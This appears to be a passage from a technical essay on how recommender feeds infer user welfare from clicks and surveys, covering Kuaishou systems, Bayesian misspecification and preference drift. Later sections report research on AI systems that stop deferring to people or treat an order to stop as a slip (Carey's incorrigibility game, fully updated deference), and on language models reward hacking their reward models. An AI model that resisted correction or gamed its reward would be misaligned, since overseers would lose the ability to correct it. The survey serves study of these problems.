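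The same clicks and replies might reflect value or irritation, so behaviour alone can't determine what the latent variable means. The model needs an anchor, a behaviour whose relation to value the designer already knows. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value.

A simplified example shows how the anchor, "See less often", works. Suppose half of all notifications have value, and users click "See less often" on 1% of all notifications but never on one that has value. They then click it on 2% of the notifications without value. If they click it on 0.3% of the notifications they reply to, then 0.3/2 = 15% of those had no value, so a reply indicates an 85% chance of value. In general, a behaviour counts as a good sign if users rarely click the button on the notifications that prompt it.

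This simple model assumes that the behaviours are related only through value, and it failed on Twitter's data, where almost all of its estimates of the chance of value were below zero. People often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, so they click the button more often on notifications they have opened. If they click it on 2.5% of those notifications, the same calculation gives a 125% chance of no value. The full model allows for this effect and gives more plausible estimates of a 65% chance of value after a click, 84% after following a link and 93% after a reply.

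The 93% is hard to accept at face value. Milli and colleagues note that people may reply because they are angry, but an angry person who replies without pressing the button counts the same as a delighted one. People who enjoy an argument also have little reason to ask for fewer.

The method also relies on data from the old recommender. For part of the estimate, Milli and colleagues compare notifications sent at random, which they assume had no value, with notifications chosen by an algorithm, half of which they assume did. Suppose users click on 2% of the random notifications and 5% of the chosen ones. The valuable half must then have a click rate of 8%, so 80% of clicks on chosen notifications would be on valuable ones. If the old algorithm had used clickbait to raise its click rate to 6%, the estimate would rise to 83%. Optimising the old feed for clicks would therefore make clicks look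 like better evidence of value. Milli and colleagues recognise this problem and call the step a heuristic for rough estimation.

They also decline to evaluate their model by engagement. If value and engagement differ, a rise in engagement can't show that the platform has measured value correctly. It would be better to test whether the model predicts survey answers, and whether more users complain or leave once the platform adopts it. Two recent systems at Kuaishou meet this standard to different degrees.

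### EASQ: learning from very few answers

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EASQ. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the video player, and the user can choose "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and people click on fewer than 2% of the prompts, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

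If one network trained on everything together, the behaviour data would drown out the answers. EASQ keeps them partly separate:

1. The main network turns information about the user and the video into an internal description.
2. A small add-on, which uses a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), learns an adjustment to that description from the questionnaire answers.
3. A main branch and a satisfaction branch each score the video, using both the description and the adjustment. Training the main branch on behaviour doesn't change the add-on, and training the satisfaction branch on answers doesn't change the main network.
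4. An extra training term passes the preferences in the answers on to the main branch, whose score is the only one the feed uses.

The extra term comes from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on human choices. For a video the user preferred (+) and one they liked less (−), the loss is

−log σ(0.1 × [log(m<sub>+</sub>/s<sub>+</sub>) − log(m<sub>−</sub>/s<sub>−</sub>)])

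Here m is the main branch's output, s is the satisfaction branch's output, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Reducing this loss raises the preferred video's main score relative to the other video's. This effect is strongest when the main branch gives the preferred video a smaller lead than the satisfaction branch does.

Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of its service. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and "Dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by 0.56% and 0.46%, and people forwarded about 2% more videos. The questionnaire results, which are the important ones by Milli and colleagues' standard, are modest. Since satisfaction and engagement rose together, the test doesn't show what the system would do if the two conflicted.

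The questionnaire also misses some of the unhappiest viewers, because it appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Suppose 1,000 people see a disturbing video, 700 swipe away at once, and 240 of the other 300 are satisfied. The survey would show about 80% satisfaction, even if only 24% of all viewers were satisfied. Google's survey has a similar gap, since it covers only items people engaged with. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid this gap in a survey at Meta by prompting people at random, including on videos they skipped.

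Li and colleagues checked whether survey answers were meaningful by comparing them with behaviour. People engaged less than usual with videos they called dissatisfying and more than usual with those they called satisfying, so most people probably weren't choosing survey answers at random, a possibility that Yu and colleagues raise about TikTok's surveys. But a survey that matched engagement perfectly would do best on this test while adding no information. A platform needs surveys for the cases where satisfaction and behaviour differ, and agreement on average doesn't show which one is right in those cases.

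### UAME: using conflict as a warning

UAME, the method from Shao and colleagues that learns a variance from conflicting behaviours, looks for misleading engagement without needing any extra survey answers. It models the score of video i as

score<sub>i</sub> = μ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>i</sub>ε

where μ<sub>i</sub> is the predicted satisfaction, σ<sub>i</sub> is the uncertainty and ε is random noise with a standard bell curve. The probability that video i belongs above video j is then

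P(i above j) = Φ((μ<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>) / √(σ<sub>i</sub>² + σ<sub>j</sub>²))

If the means are 1.0 and 0.6, this is 92% when both variances are 0.04, but only 66% when both are 0.5.

The training labels are rankings of videos by several predicted behaviours, such as clicks, watch time, likes and comments. When these rankings disagree about which of two videos should come first, no pair of means can match them all, so the model reduces its loss by raising the variances. Another term raises the variance of videos whose rank varies most between behaviours.

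UAME then gives each pair of videos a training weight:

weight = 2 × (U − U<sub>min</sub>) / (U<sub>max</sub> − U<sub>min</sub>)

U is the sum of the two variances, and the minimum and maximum come from the pairs in the same training batch. If U ranges from 0.08 to 1, the first pair in the example gets a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 2. Pairs whose signals agree therefore have almost no effect on training. When the feed runs, it ranks by μ alone. Unlike a risk penalty, the uncertainty never directly lowers a doubtful video's score.

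In offline tests, adding UAME to EASQ raised the share of lists with a satisfying video in the top five, as measured by the questionnaire, from 81.9% to 90.6%, and the share with one in first place from 48.5% to 53.1%. But EASQ had already trained on questionnaire answers, so the tests don't show that conflict between behaviours can replace a survey.

The live evidence is weaker, because that test measured only behaviour. On top of EASQ, watch time rose by 0.22%, likes by 1.35%, comments by 0.64% and a measure of retention by 0.015%. Shao and colleagues call these satisfaction metrics, but EASQ's own live test included questionnaire answers, so Kuaishou could have collected them here too.

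A third Kuaishou system, *DrEM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), addresses uncertainty about the predicted behaviours themselves by estimating how often prediction errors put two videos in the wrong order. If the predicted comment rates are 5% and 4%, each with a standard error of 0.2 on the log-odds scale, the true order has about a 20% chance of being the reverse. The method assumes that these errors average zero. It can correct a mistaken comment rate, but it makes no correction when the rate is right and the comments are angry. The live gains were again all in engagement or retention, and most were smaller when Kuaishou added the method to EASQ.

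### Errors that every signal shares

UAME can give an item high uncertainty only if the item's rank on at least one behaviour differs from its rank on the others. In a hypothetical list of ten videos, a sewing tutorial might rank first for watch time, fourth for shares, sixth for clicks and ninth for comments, because it is long and gives people little to argue about. The standard deviation of those ranks is 2.9. An enraging clip might rank second for watch time, third for clicks, and first for both shares and comments, with a standard deviation of only 0.8. UAME would therefore treat the clip as a safer choice than the tutorial.

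Likes might show that other engagement with the clip is misleading. In the example from X's feed, the angry political post had a much lower like rate than the landscape, which UAME could register as a conflict between signals. But people also like posts that express their own anger, and in those cases all the signals agree.

Shao and colleagues measure how far the behaviours depart from the survey for each pair of videos. Their gap is the share of behaviours that disagree with the questionnaire about which video is better. With eight behaviours, the gap and the conflict between the behaviours relate as follows, where conflict is the share on one side multiplied by the share on the other:

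| Behaviours that match the survey | Gap | Conflict between behaviours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

Conflict between behaviours is a good warning only in the top half of the table. In the last row, the behaviours all agree but are completely wrong.

The theoretical argument for UAME assumes that the gap grows with conflict on average. This is plausible because evenly split behaviours always have a gap of 0.5, while unanimous ones have an average gap equal to their error rate. But the assumption can hold even when there are many confident errors. Suppose half of all pairs are unanimous, half are evenly split, and one in ten of the unanimous pairs is wrong. The correlation between conflict and the gap is then 0.69, close to the 0.65 that Shao and colleagues found between the learned variance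 and the gap. A system could therefore show a correlation of that size and still rate many enraging clips as certain.

Another analysis counts against this worry. Shao and colleagues sorted pairs into five groups by the size of the gap, and average uncertainty rose steadily from the group with the smallest gaps to the group with the largest. If unanimous errors had filled that last group, its average should have dropped. So on Kuaishou, the pairs with the largest gaps were probably not mostly ones where the behaviours agreed.

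It is less clear how far this carries over. The highest group could still contain a minority of confident errors. The analysis also used a version of UAME built on EASQ, in which the questionnaire and the behaviours can pull a score in opposite directions, and that may itself have raised the variance. If so, the higher variance only reflected an error that the survey had revealed. The comparison also cannot detect errors that the questionnaire shares.

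### What a satisfied answer means

Surveys can help correct errors that the behaviours share, because the ranking also learns from direct answers. If people who watch enraging clips tend to answer "Dissatisfied", EASQ can learn to rank such clips lower even when every behaviour favours them. It has to learn this mostly from answers about similar videos, since a video with a million views yields fewer than 100 answers. Still, this is an advantage over any method that uses only behaviour.

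Surveys can show that engagement is misleading a platform only if the answers reflect users' welfare. Li and colleagues base their question on the theory of experienced utility, which holds that asking people directly is a good way to learn how an experience felt. They distinguish this from people's longer-term interests and values. But someone who has just watched a political opponent humiliated may feel satisfied, and so may someone who watches an extreme dieting video or believes a false rumour. In those cases the survey answers match the other signals, and the model becomes more confident in the same mistake.

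Different survey questions can give different rankings. Bakhshi and colleagues compared answers to three questions, which covered whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received between 59,000 and 76,000 answers from 18 countries. Intention to return had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest, so neither accounts for more than 40% of its variation. The correlation with "worth your time" was 0.69 for videos about learning, DIY and motivation, but 0.51 for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion.

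Bakhshi and colleagues chose the question about returning because it best predicted whether people used the platform the next day. Predicting this is useful to the platform, but a person who can't stop watching something they regret could truthfully answer "very likely". Rating whether a video was "worth your time" requires something closer to a considered judgement, although people still do it moments after the video ends.

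A platform could ask a few of the same people to rate the videos again a week later. Many would have forgotten a short video by then, and even fewer would answer than the first time. But if ratings for one type of video fell much further than ratings for the others, the platform would have a new reason to demote that type, one it couldn't have found in its behaviour data or first survey.

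## What does a Bayesian recommender learn when its model of welfare is wrong?

A recommender can learn about welfare from clicks or survey answers only by assuming something about why people click or answer. If that assumption is wrong, a system that follows Bayes' rule perfectly can become more confident in a wrong conclusion with every new observation.

### When longer sessions mean happier users

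Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with a reflective and an impulsive side also shows when a platform can safely assume that people stay because they are enjoying themselves. The model's average benefits and session lengths come from two formulas:

Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is an item's average value, W is the value of the user's time, and q and p are the chances that the user's reflective and impulsive sides want another item. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. They prove that if the content with the longest sessions isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish or take longer to satisfy people while giving them less per item. The second case can happen to someone with perfect self-control, for whom p is 0. Suppose W is 1 and a platform replaces good repair videos with padded ones. If v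 falls from 1.3 to 1.1 and q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the average session doubles from 10 items to 20, but the user's benefit falls from 3 units to 2.

Moreish content can also be more enjoyable, so removing all of it isn't always best. Suppose v = 1.3 + 0.4p and q = 0.9. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 increases the user's benefit from 3 to 4. The benefit then falls, reaching zero at p ≈ 0.87, and above that the user quits. A platform that maximised session length would set p just below 0.87, where the user gets almost no benefit.

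Engagement is a fair guide when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. If p never exceeds α and v always stays within β of some typical value v<sub>0</sub>, a platform that maximises session length costs the user at most

2β × (session length under the best feed) + α(v<sub>0</sub> + β)/(1 − α)

With v<sub>0</sub> = 1.3, α = 0.05, β = 0.02 and a best session of 10 items, the loss is at most 0.47 units, compared with the roughly 3 units that the best feed gives. If β is 0.1, the limit rises to 2.07, and the guarantee is too weak to be of much use. The items in a feed that mixes news, jokes and quarrels probably differ greatly in value.

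Surveys can help a platform find out which situation it is in, but only if staff compare answers between versions of the feed. With v = 1.3, q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the formulas imply that users who saw 10 items gained 1.4 units on average, while those who saw 20 gained 4.4. Staff who compared these two groups might decide to make sessions longer. But the users with long sessions were mostly people whose reflective side had wanted more, and the average user would have been better off with p at zero.

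Some behaviour is informative too. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content is probably moreish. It is probably also moreish if many people leave when the app suggests a break, since the break gives them a chance to reflect.

### The least bad wrong answer

Bayes' rule can only move probability between the hypotheses that a model contains. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show where the probability goes when the truth isn't among them. The posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

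Divergence = average of log(true probability of the data / probability under the hypothesis)

Suppose 40% of viewers engage with a post, but the model allows only 20% or 60%. The divergences are 0.105 and 0.081, so 60% is the better approximation. If the two rates start with equal probability, 80 engagements from 200 showings favour 60% by about 110 to 1. After 400 engagements from 1,000 showings, the odds are about 17 billion to 1. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the general result needs further conditions, but a choice between two fixed rates is straightforward.

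"Least bad" here means best at predicting the recorded data. If a feed records only clicks, the posterior gives the most weight to the model that predicts clicks best, even if that model is very wrong about welfare.

### A hundred clicks and ten answers

Consider a post that leaves its viewers 0.5 units worse off on average and has an engagement bias of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each click as a noisy number on the welfare scale instead of a yes or no:

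click = w + b + noise

Here w is welfare (−0.5), b is the bias (1), and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The platform's prior for w is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The platform treats clicks as unbiased reports of welfare, so its model sets b to 0.

After 100 clicks averaging 0.5, the posterior mean for welfare is 100 × 0.5/101 = 0.495 and the standard deviation is 1/√101, or 0.10. The true value is ten standard deviations from that mean. The platform cannot detect this error from the clicks, because the model is well calibrated about them. It predicts an average of about 0.5, which matches what the platform observes.

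Now suppose the platform allows for bias and gives b a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With unlimited clicks, the platform can learn that w + b = 0.5, but not how to divide the 0.5 between welfare and bias. A welfare of −0.5 with a bias of 1 predicts the same clicks as a welfare of 0.5 with no bias. Welfare is therefore **non-identifiable**. Because the two priors are equally wide, the model splits the sum evenly and estimates welfare at 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

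This doubt is reasonable, since the true value is now only about one standard deviation from the estimate. But the mean is still positive, and the model gives the post a 64% chance of being good for people. The ranking may not change either. If the posts' biases are independent and have the same prior, then with unlimited clicks every post's estimate is halved and the order stays the same.

Ten unbiased survey answers make a much bigger difference. Suppose they average −0.5 and each has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule weights each source by one over its variance, which is 2 for the estimate from clicks and 10 for the answers:

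(2 × 0.25 + 10 × −0.5) / 12 = −0.375

The standard deviation falls to 1/√12, or 0.29.

| Treatment of bias | Data | Estimated welfare | Standard deviation | Deviations from the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed to be zero | 100 clicks | 0.495 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Assumed to be zero | 10,000 clicks | 0.500 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Assumed to be zero | 100 clicks, 10 answers | 0.405 | 0.09 | 9.5 |
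| Unknown | Unlimited clicks | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| Unknown | Unlimited clicks, 10 answers | −0.375 | 0.29 | 0.4 |

The same ten answers barely change the estimate of the model that assumes no bias, because it treats an answer as no more informative than a click. After a million clicks, that model would need more than a million such answers before its estimate fell below zero, while the model with unknown bias needs two. Doubt about the bias lets a few survey answers outweigh any number of clicks, but it doesn't correct the estimate without them.

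The survey answers can also improve estimates for posts that nobody has surveyed. If a second angry post has the same bias and its clicks average 0.6, the ten answers about the first post lower the second's estimated welfare from 0.23 to −0.25. But if viewers overstated their welfare by 0.5 units when surveyed, the ten answers would average zero, and the first post's estimate would be 0.04.

Another way to infer welfare from behaviour is to assume a rule that links choices to preferences, as PEAR does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the standard rules are far simpler than real human behaviour and may lead to unsound conclusions. They work out how far behaviour can depart from each rule before the inferred preferences are wrong.

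### Treating the ranking formula as evidence

A system can also doubt the objective that its designers wrote down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written objective as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the setting they have in mind:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in that setting)

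A higher β means more trust in the designer. The system then uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over the true objective from the written one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot whose designer wanted it to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The test maps included lava, which was absent from the designer's map. A robot that took the written objective literally would sometimes drive through the lava. The new method left the value of lava uncertain, because any value would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's map. The robot then planned for the worst plausible objective and mostly avoided the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average would have discarded the uncertainty. The drawback of planning for the worst case is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

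The same idea could apply to a feed when new kinds of content appear. Suppose staff gave replies a high weight after testing the feed on hobby groups, where most replies were friendly. That choice fits two objectives equally well, one that values every reply and one that values only friendly replies. Suppose an angry thread is worth 1 under the first objective and −0.5 under the second. If the two objectives are equally likely, the thread's expected value is 0.25, so a feed that maximises the average would show it, but a feed that maximises the worst-case value would not.

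This protection disappears if angry threads were already common during testing. The method then assumes that the staff's weights worked well for those threads too. If the staff had judged the test by session length, the system could infer that they wanted angry threads. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work. They also say the method needs a prior that gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true objective.

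The robot did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. A ranking formula that receives only the probability of a reply has a similar problem, since it can't distinguish friendly replies from angry ones.

### What the objective leaves out

Doubt about the weights in a formula doesn't help with something the formula omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give the example of a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The ranking optimises only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure.

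Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system optimises, all four reach 5 and the total rises to 20. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1, and the total falls to 14.1. The measured part of the objective, revenue plus engagement quality, rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

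Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If a system settles after optimising an incomplete objective, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Total value also eventually falls below any given level if pushing any attribute too far becomes impossible or not worth the sacrifice, and if an omitted attribute can get bad enough. The result applies whichever attributes the designers include.

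The theorem describes unlimited optimisation, so it doesn't estimate how much damage a real feed does. People can leave a feed, and a community's well-being depends on many other things. But the theorem does show that an objective can work well for years and then become harmful without any change in its formula.

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, which is difficult if nobody knows what they are. Another is to keep revising the objective. In the example, revenue and engagement quality are the right things to optimise at first, because they are scarce and raising them lowers diversity and well-being only slightly. Once all four reach 5, the designers need to change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision guarantees improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly relative to the revisions. But the designers have to know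 roughly how high well-being is to tell when to revise.

### When a system stops asking

If designers can't foresee every error, they might hope that an uncertain system will let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a formal argument for this. In its model, a robot can act at once or first give a human the chance to switch it off. If the human is fairly rational and the robot is unsure what the human wants, the robot does better on average by leaving the switch working. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if people make mistakes, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain.

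The equivalent for a feed is to ask somebody before showing a post. With the estimate of 0.25 and its standard deviation of 0.71, showing the post without asking has an expected value of 0.25. If the feed first asked someone who knew the true value, and showed the post only if that value was positive, the expected value would be 0.42. Under the model that assumed no bias, the expected gain from asking would be less than a millionth of a unit after 100 clicks, even though the post is harming people.

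This is related to the problem of *fully updated deference*. An uncertain system defers to people because they have information it lacks. But it may do even better by learning that information from them and then acting on its own, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

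If the system has learned the right values, it may do little harm when it stops deferring. The danger is greater if its uncertainty disappears while its error remains. In the example, a model that assumes no bias reaches this point after 100 clicks. The model with unknown bias never reaches it through clicks alone, because its standard deviation can't fall below 0.71. Many survey answers could reduce its uncertainty further, but the model would then be overconfident if those answers were biased.

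*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a system may misread even the objections. In one of the paper's games, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54, so it ranks the action best whatever the person prefers. Its model also assumes that people give the right instruction more than 99% of the time, so it treats an instruction to stop as a rare slip. The −50 outcome happens in 5% of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5 units, more than the 2 units that anyone could gain. More instructions don't help, because the posterior doesn't converge to the truth.

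Carey also considers a system with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The person can then get an expected value of 0.9, provided the system can't find a way around the rule. Feeds already have a few rules of this kind. For example, X removes posts from blocked accounts before scoring, so they stay out however much the user is predicted to enjoy them.

### When several models share an error

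Another way to look for errors is to train several models and see where they disagree. Researchers have studied this most closely in language-model training. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model often learns to produce answers that score well but aren't good. Researchers call this reward hacking, and feeds have a similar problem.

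Using several reward models reduces the problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble almost always did better than a single model. In its tests, when the system picked the best-scoring of many answers, using the lowest score from any model in the ensemble or penalising disagreement between the models prevented overoptimisation entirely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that discounts rewards partly according to disagreement within an ensemble.

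Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?* why this isn't a full solution. For each of three tasks, they trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, from five separately pretrained networks. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but often ranked different answers best once a system searched for high scores. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately. Even so, some failures scored well with every member. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy became too brief, those trained for general quality became too wordy, and assistants overused stock formats.

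Research since 2025 has found shared errors in many settings:

- **Pretraining.** Christian et al. (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differed in the values they favoured, across a range of sizes. Enough preference data could narrow the gap.
- **Accuracy.** *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.
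- **Panels of judges.** In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.
- **Voting.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, against 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

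Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. Suppose each of J judges makes an error c that all of them share, plus an independent error u of its own. Then

Variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement among judges doesn't reflect the error they share. Suppose five judges have a shared error with variance 1 and individual errors with variance 0.25. Their disagreement is 0.2, while the error variance of their average is 1.05. If five other judges have no shared error and individual errors with variance 4, their disagreement is 3.2, sixteen times as large, but their average is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.8.

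Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error can't be detected from the judges' scores alone. If the true quality of each answer were higher by some amount and every judge's error on it were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. The same problem arises with w + b = 0.5, where the data are clicks instead of judges' scores. A feed that trains five engagement models on the same replies gets five estimates of w + b, which don't separate w from b.

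In a test on school maths problems, a small language model produced 32 answers to each of 120 questions, and five judges scored them to pick the best. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Penalising disagreement between the judges gave 10.8%, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 36.7%. The language model rarely got an answer right, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from penalising disagreement.

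Detecting an error that the whole ensemble shares requires a measure of quality from outside it. But noise in that measure looks exactly like a shared error, so Afrin and Shihab recommend using two measures whose errors are independent. In their data, two outside judges had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. Welfare is more like the open-ended questions, so a platform that measured it with a survey and an AI judge might find that the two disagreed, with no exact answer to check them against.

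### Is misspecification just too little doubt?

A defender of Bayesian methods can reply that all these systems failed because they weren't uncertain enough. The model that treated clicks as reliable assigned no probability to their being biased, and Carey's faulty systems assigned none to a sign error. On this view, a system with a broad enough prior would have behaved well.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* makes this case about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimise for it. The essay imagines 1,005 things that people might care about. Five are known to matter, and a hundred of the others also matter, but it is not known which hundred. A system that includes this information in its calculation becomes cautious about sacrificing any of the 1,005, without needing a special safety rule. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* accepts that maximising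 expected value is best if the prior covers everything relevant, but argues that no real system could have such a prior, because the world is more complicated than any model of it.

In the clicks example, more doubt about the bias shrinks the welfare estimate towards zero but never makes it negative. If the prior for the bias is centred on zero and has standard deviation s, unlimited clicks give an estimated welfare of 0.5/(1 + s²), which is 0.25 when s is 1, 0.10 when s is 2, and 0.05 when s is 3. With a prior centred on a bias of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is −0.25, which has the right sign. But a platform that uses this prior assumes that clicks tend to overstate welfare, and it needs a reason for that assumption.

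More doubt can still change the ranking if it is greater for some posts than others. Suppose the angry post's bias has a standard deviation of 3, and a cooking video's has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the video's clicks average 0.4, its estimated welfare is 0.4/1.25 = 0.32, well above the angry post's 0.05. Ranking by clicks would have put the angry post first. This is the best case for uncertainty-aware ranking in this example, because the platform only needs to know that clicks are a less reliable guide for angry posts, not the direction of the error. If the platform swapped the two standard deviations by mistake, the angry post would score 0.40 and the video 0.04.

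The reply is right about what went wrong, but it is harder to carry out than it sounds. Someone has to anticipate angry replies, then inflated survey answers, then the harm a false rumour does to a shopkeeper. Carey argues that reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable, so real systems will rely on approximations that can be wrong.

A platform can catch some errors that its prior left out by testing the model's predictions against new kinds of data. After 100 clicks, the model that assumed no bias predicts that ten survey answers will average 0.495, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The actual average is −0.5, three standard deviations lower, and a result that low would happen by chance less than once in 700 tries. Staff who ran this test would have good reason to replace the model. Updating the old model on the ten answers would lower its estimate only to 0.405,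 still with a standard deviation of less than 0.1.

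## What if the feed changes what people want and what gets posted?

A system that learns a person's tastes usually treats them as fixed while it learns. If recommendations change those tastes, even a perfect estimate of what someone wants today isn't enough, because the platform needs to know what that person would come to want under each feed it could run. Two feeds could both be based on accurate estimates of a person's tastes and still leave that person with very different ones. The posts change too, because their writers notice which ones do well.

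### A taste that keeps growing

In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, each item has a score s for each user, and the system predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s). High-scoring items appear more often. The user's true chance of liking the item is a little different:

true chance = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e<sup>−s²</sup>

Here γ is how easily the user is influenced, from 0 to 1. The factor α is the smaller of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift r(s) is positive for items the user already leans towards and negative for the rest. It is largest for mild preferences, because firm opinions have less room to shift further.

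Suppose s = 0.5 and γ = 0.5. The system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. If the system corrects its prediction to 79%, the true chance rises to 85%. When it corrects again to 85%, the true chance rises to 86%. The gap between the predicted and true chances shrinks from 17 points to less than 2, so the model becomes well calibrated about a taste that the feed has helped to strengthen.

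Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, this process has only one equilibrium, a user with no preferences at all. Any slight preference moves the user away from it. In their simulations, 1% of 100,000 items were problematic, and users started with some interest in them. The chance of seeing a problematic item kept rising, even when only 0.1% of items were problematic. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones led users to them.

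Slowing the system's updates kept recommendations more varied. A Bayesian model that assumes fixed tastes automatically updates more slowly over time, because each new click counts for less than the one before. A model that allows for changing tastes keeps giving recent clicks a high weight, so it follows shifts in taste faster. In this case, more doubt about a person's tastes could speed up amplification.

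Changing the learning rate of a live system was impractical, so Facebook tested a demotion instead. It multiplied the scores of videos with borderline nudity by 0.1 for 37,000 people who had seen such content in more than a quarter of their videos in a week, and left the feeds of a similar group unchanged. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this content than the second, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The widening gap fits the model, but the test didn't measure people's tastes, and the gap may have widened only because the feed had fewer clicks on borderline videos to learn from.

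### Harm the feed never shows

A feed can also lead people towards harmful content without ever showing it. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) assume that the platform knows which items are harmful and never recommends them.

 People find them elsewhere. At each step, a user either clicks a recommended item or picks something from everything that exists, harmful items included. The chance of harm is then

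P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × harmful share of the user's own picks

and the platform maximises P(click) − λ × P(harm), where λ is the weight it gives to harm.

If tastes are fixed, the harmful share is constant, so every extra click reduces harm. Suppose the share is 20%, and a user would click boxing highlights 80% of the time and cooking videos 70% of the time. The chance of harm is 4% with boxing and 6% with cooking. Boxing gets more clicks and causes less harm, so the ranking that maximises clicks remains the best one under a harm penalty, for any λ.

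Now suppose people drift towards what they watch. In the model, a user's profile moves part of the way towards each item they consume, while their inherent taste pulls it back. If months of boxing highlights raise the harmful share to 40% and months of cooking lower it to 10%, the chance of harm becomes 8% for boxing and 3% for cooking. Cooking is then the better choice whenever λ is above 2.

Chee and colleagues prove that one obvious remedy can do arbitrarily badly. The remedy is to work out the tastes that the current ranking leads to, choose the best ranking for those tastes, and repeat. Each round treats the latest tastes as fixed, so it always picks the click-maximising ranking, whatever the value of λ. A platform that regularly retrains on recent behaviour does something similar.

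Their own method calculates how a small change in recommendations would move a user's long-run tastes, and includes that effect in the objective. They tested it with user and film profiles learned from real MovieLens ratings, while the drift came from their formula. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" for violence, profanity or any of three other categories. These are the results for science fiction, with λ = 100:

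| Policy | Clicks | Harmful picks | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models the drift | 81.2% | 3.7% | −2.9 |
| Assumes fixed tastes | 74.9% | 5.4% | −4.6 |
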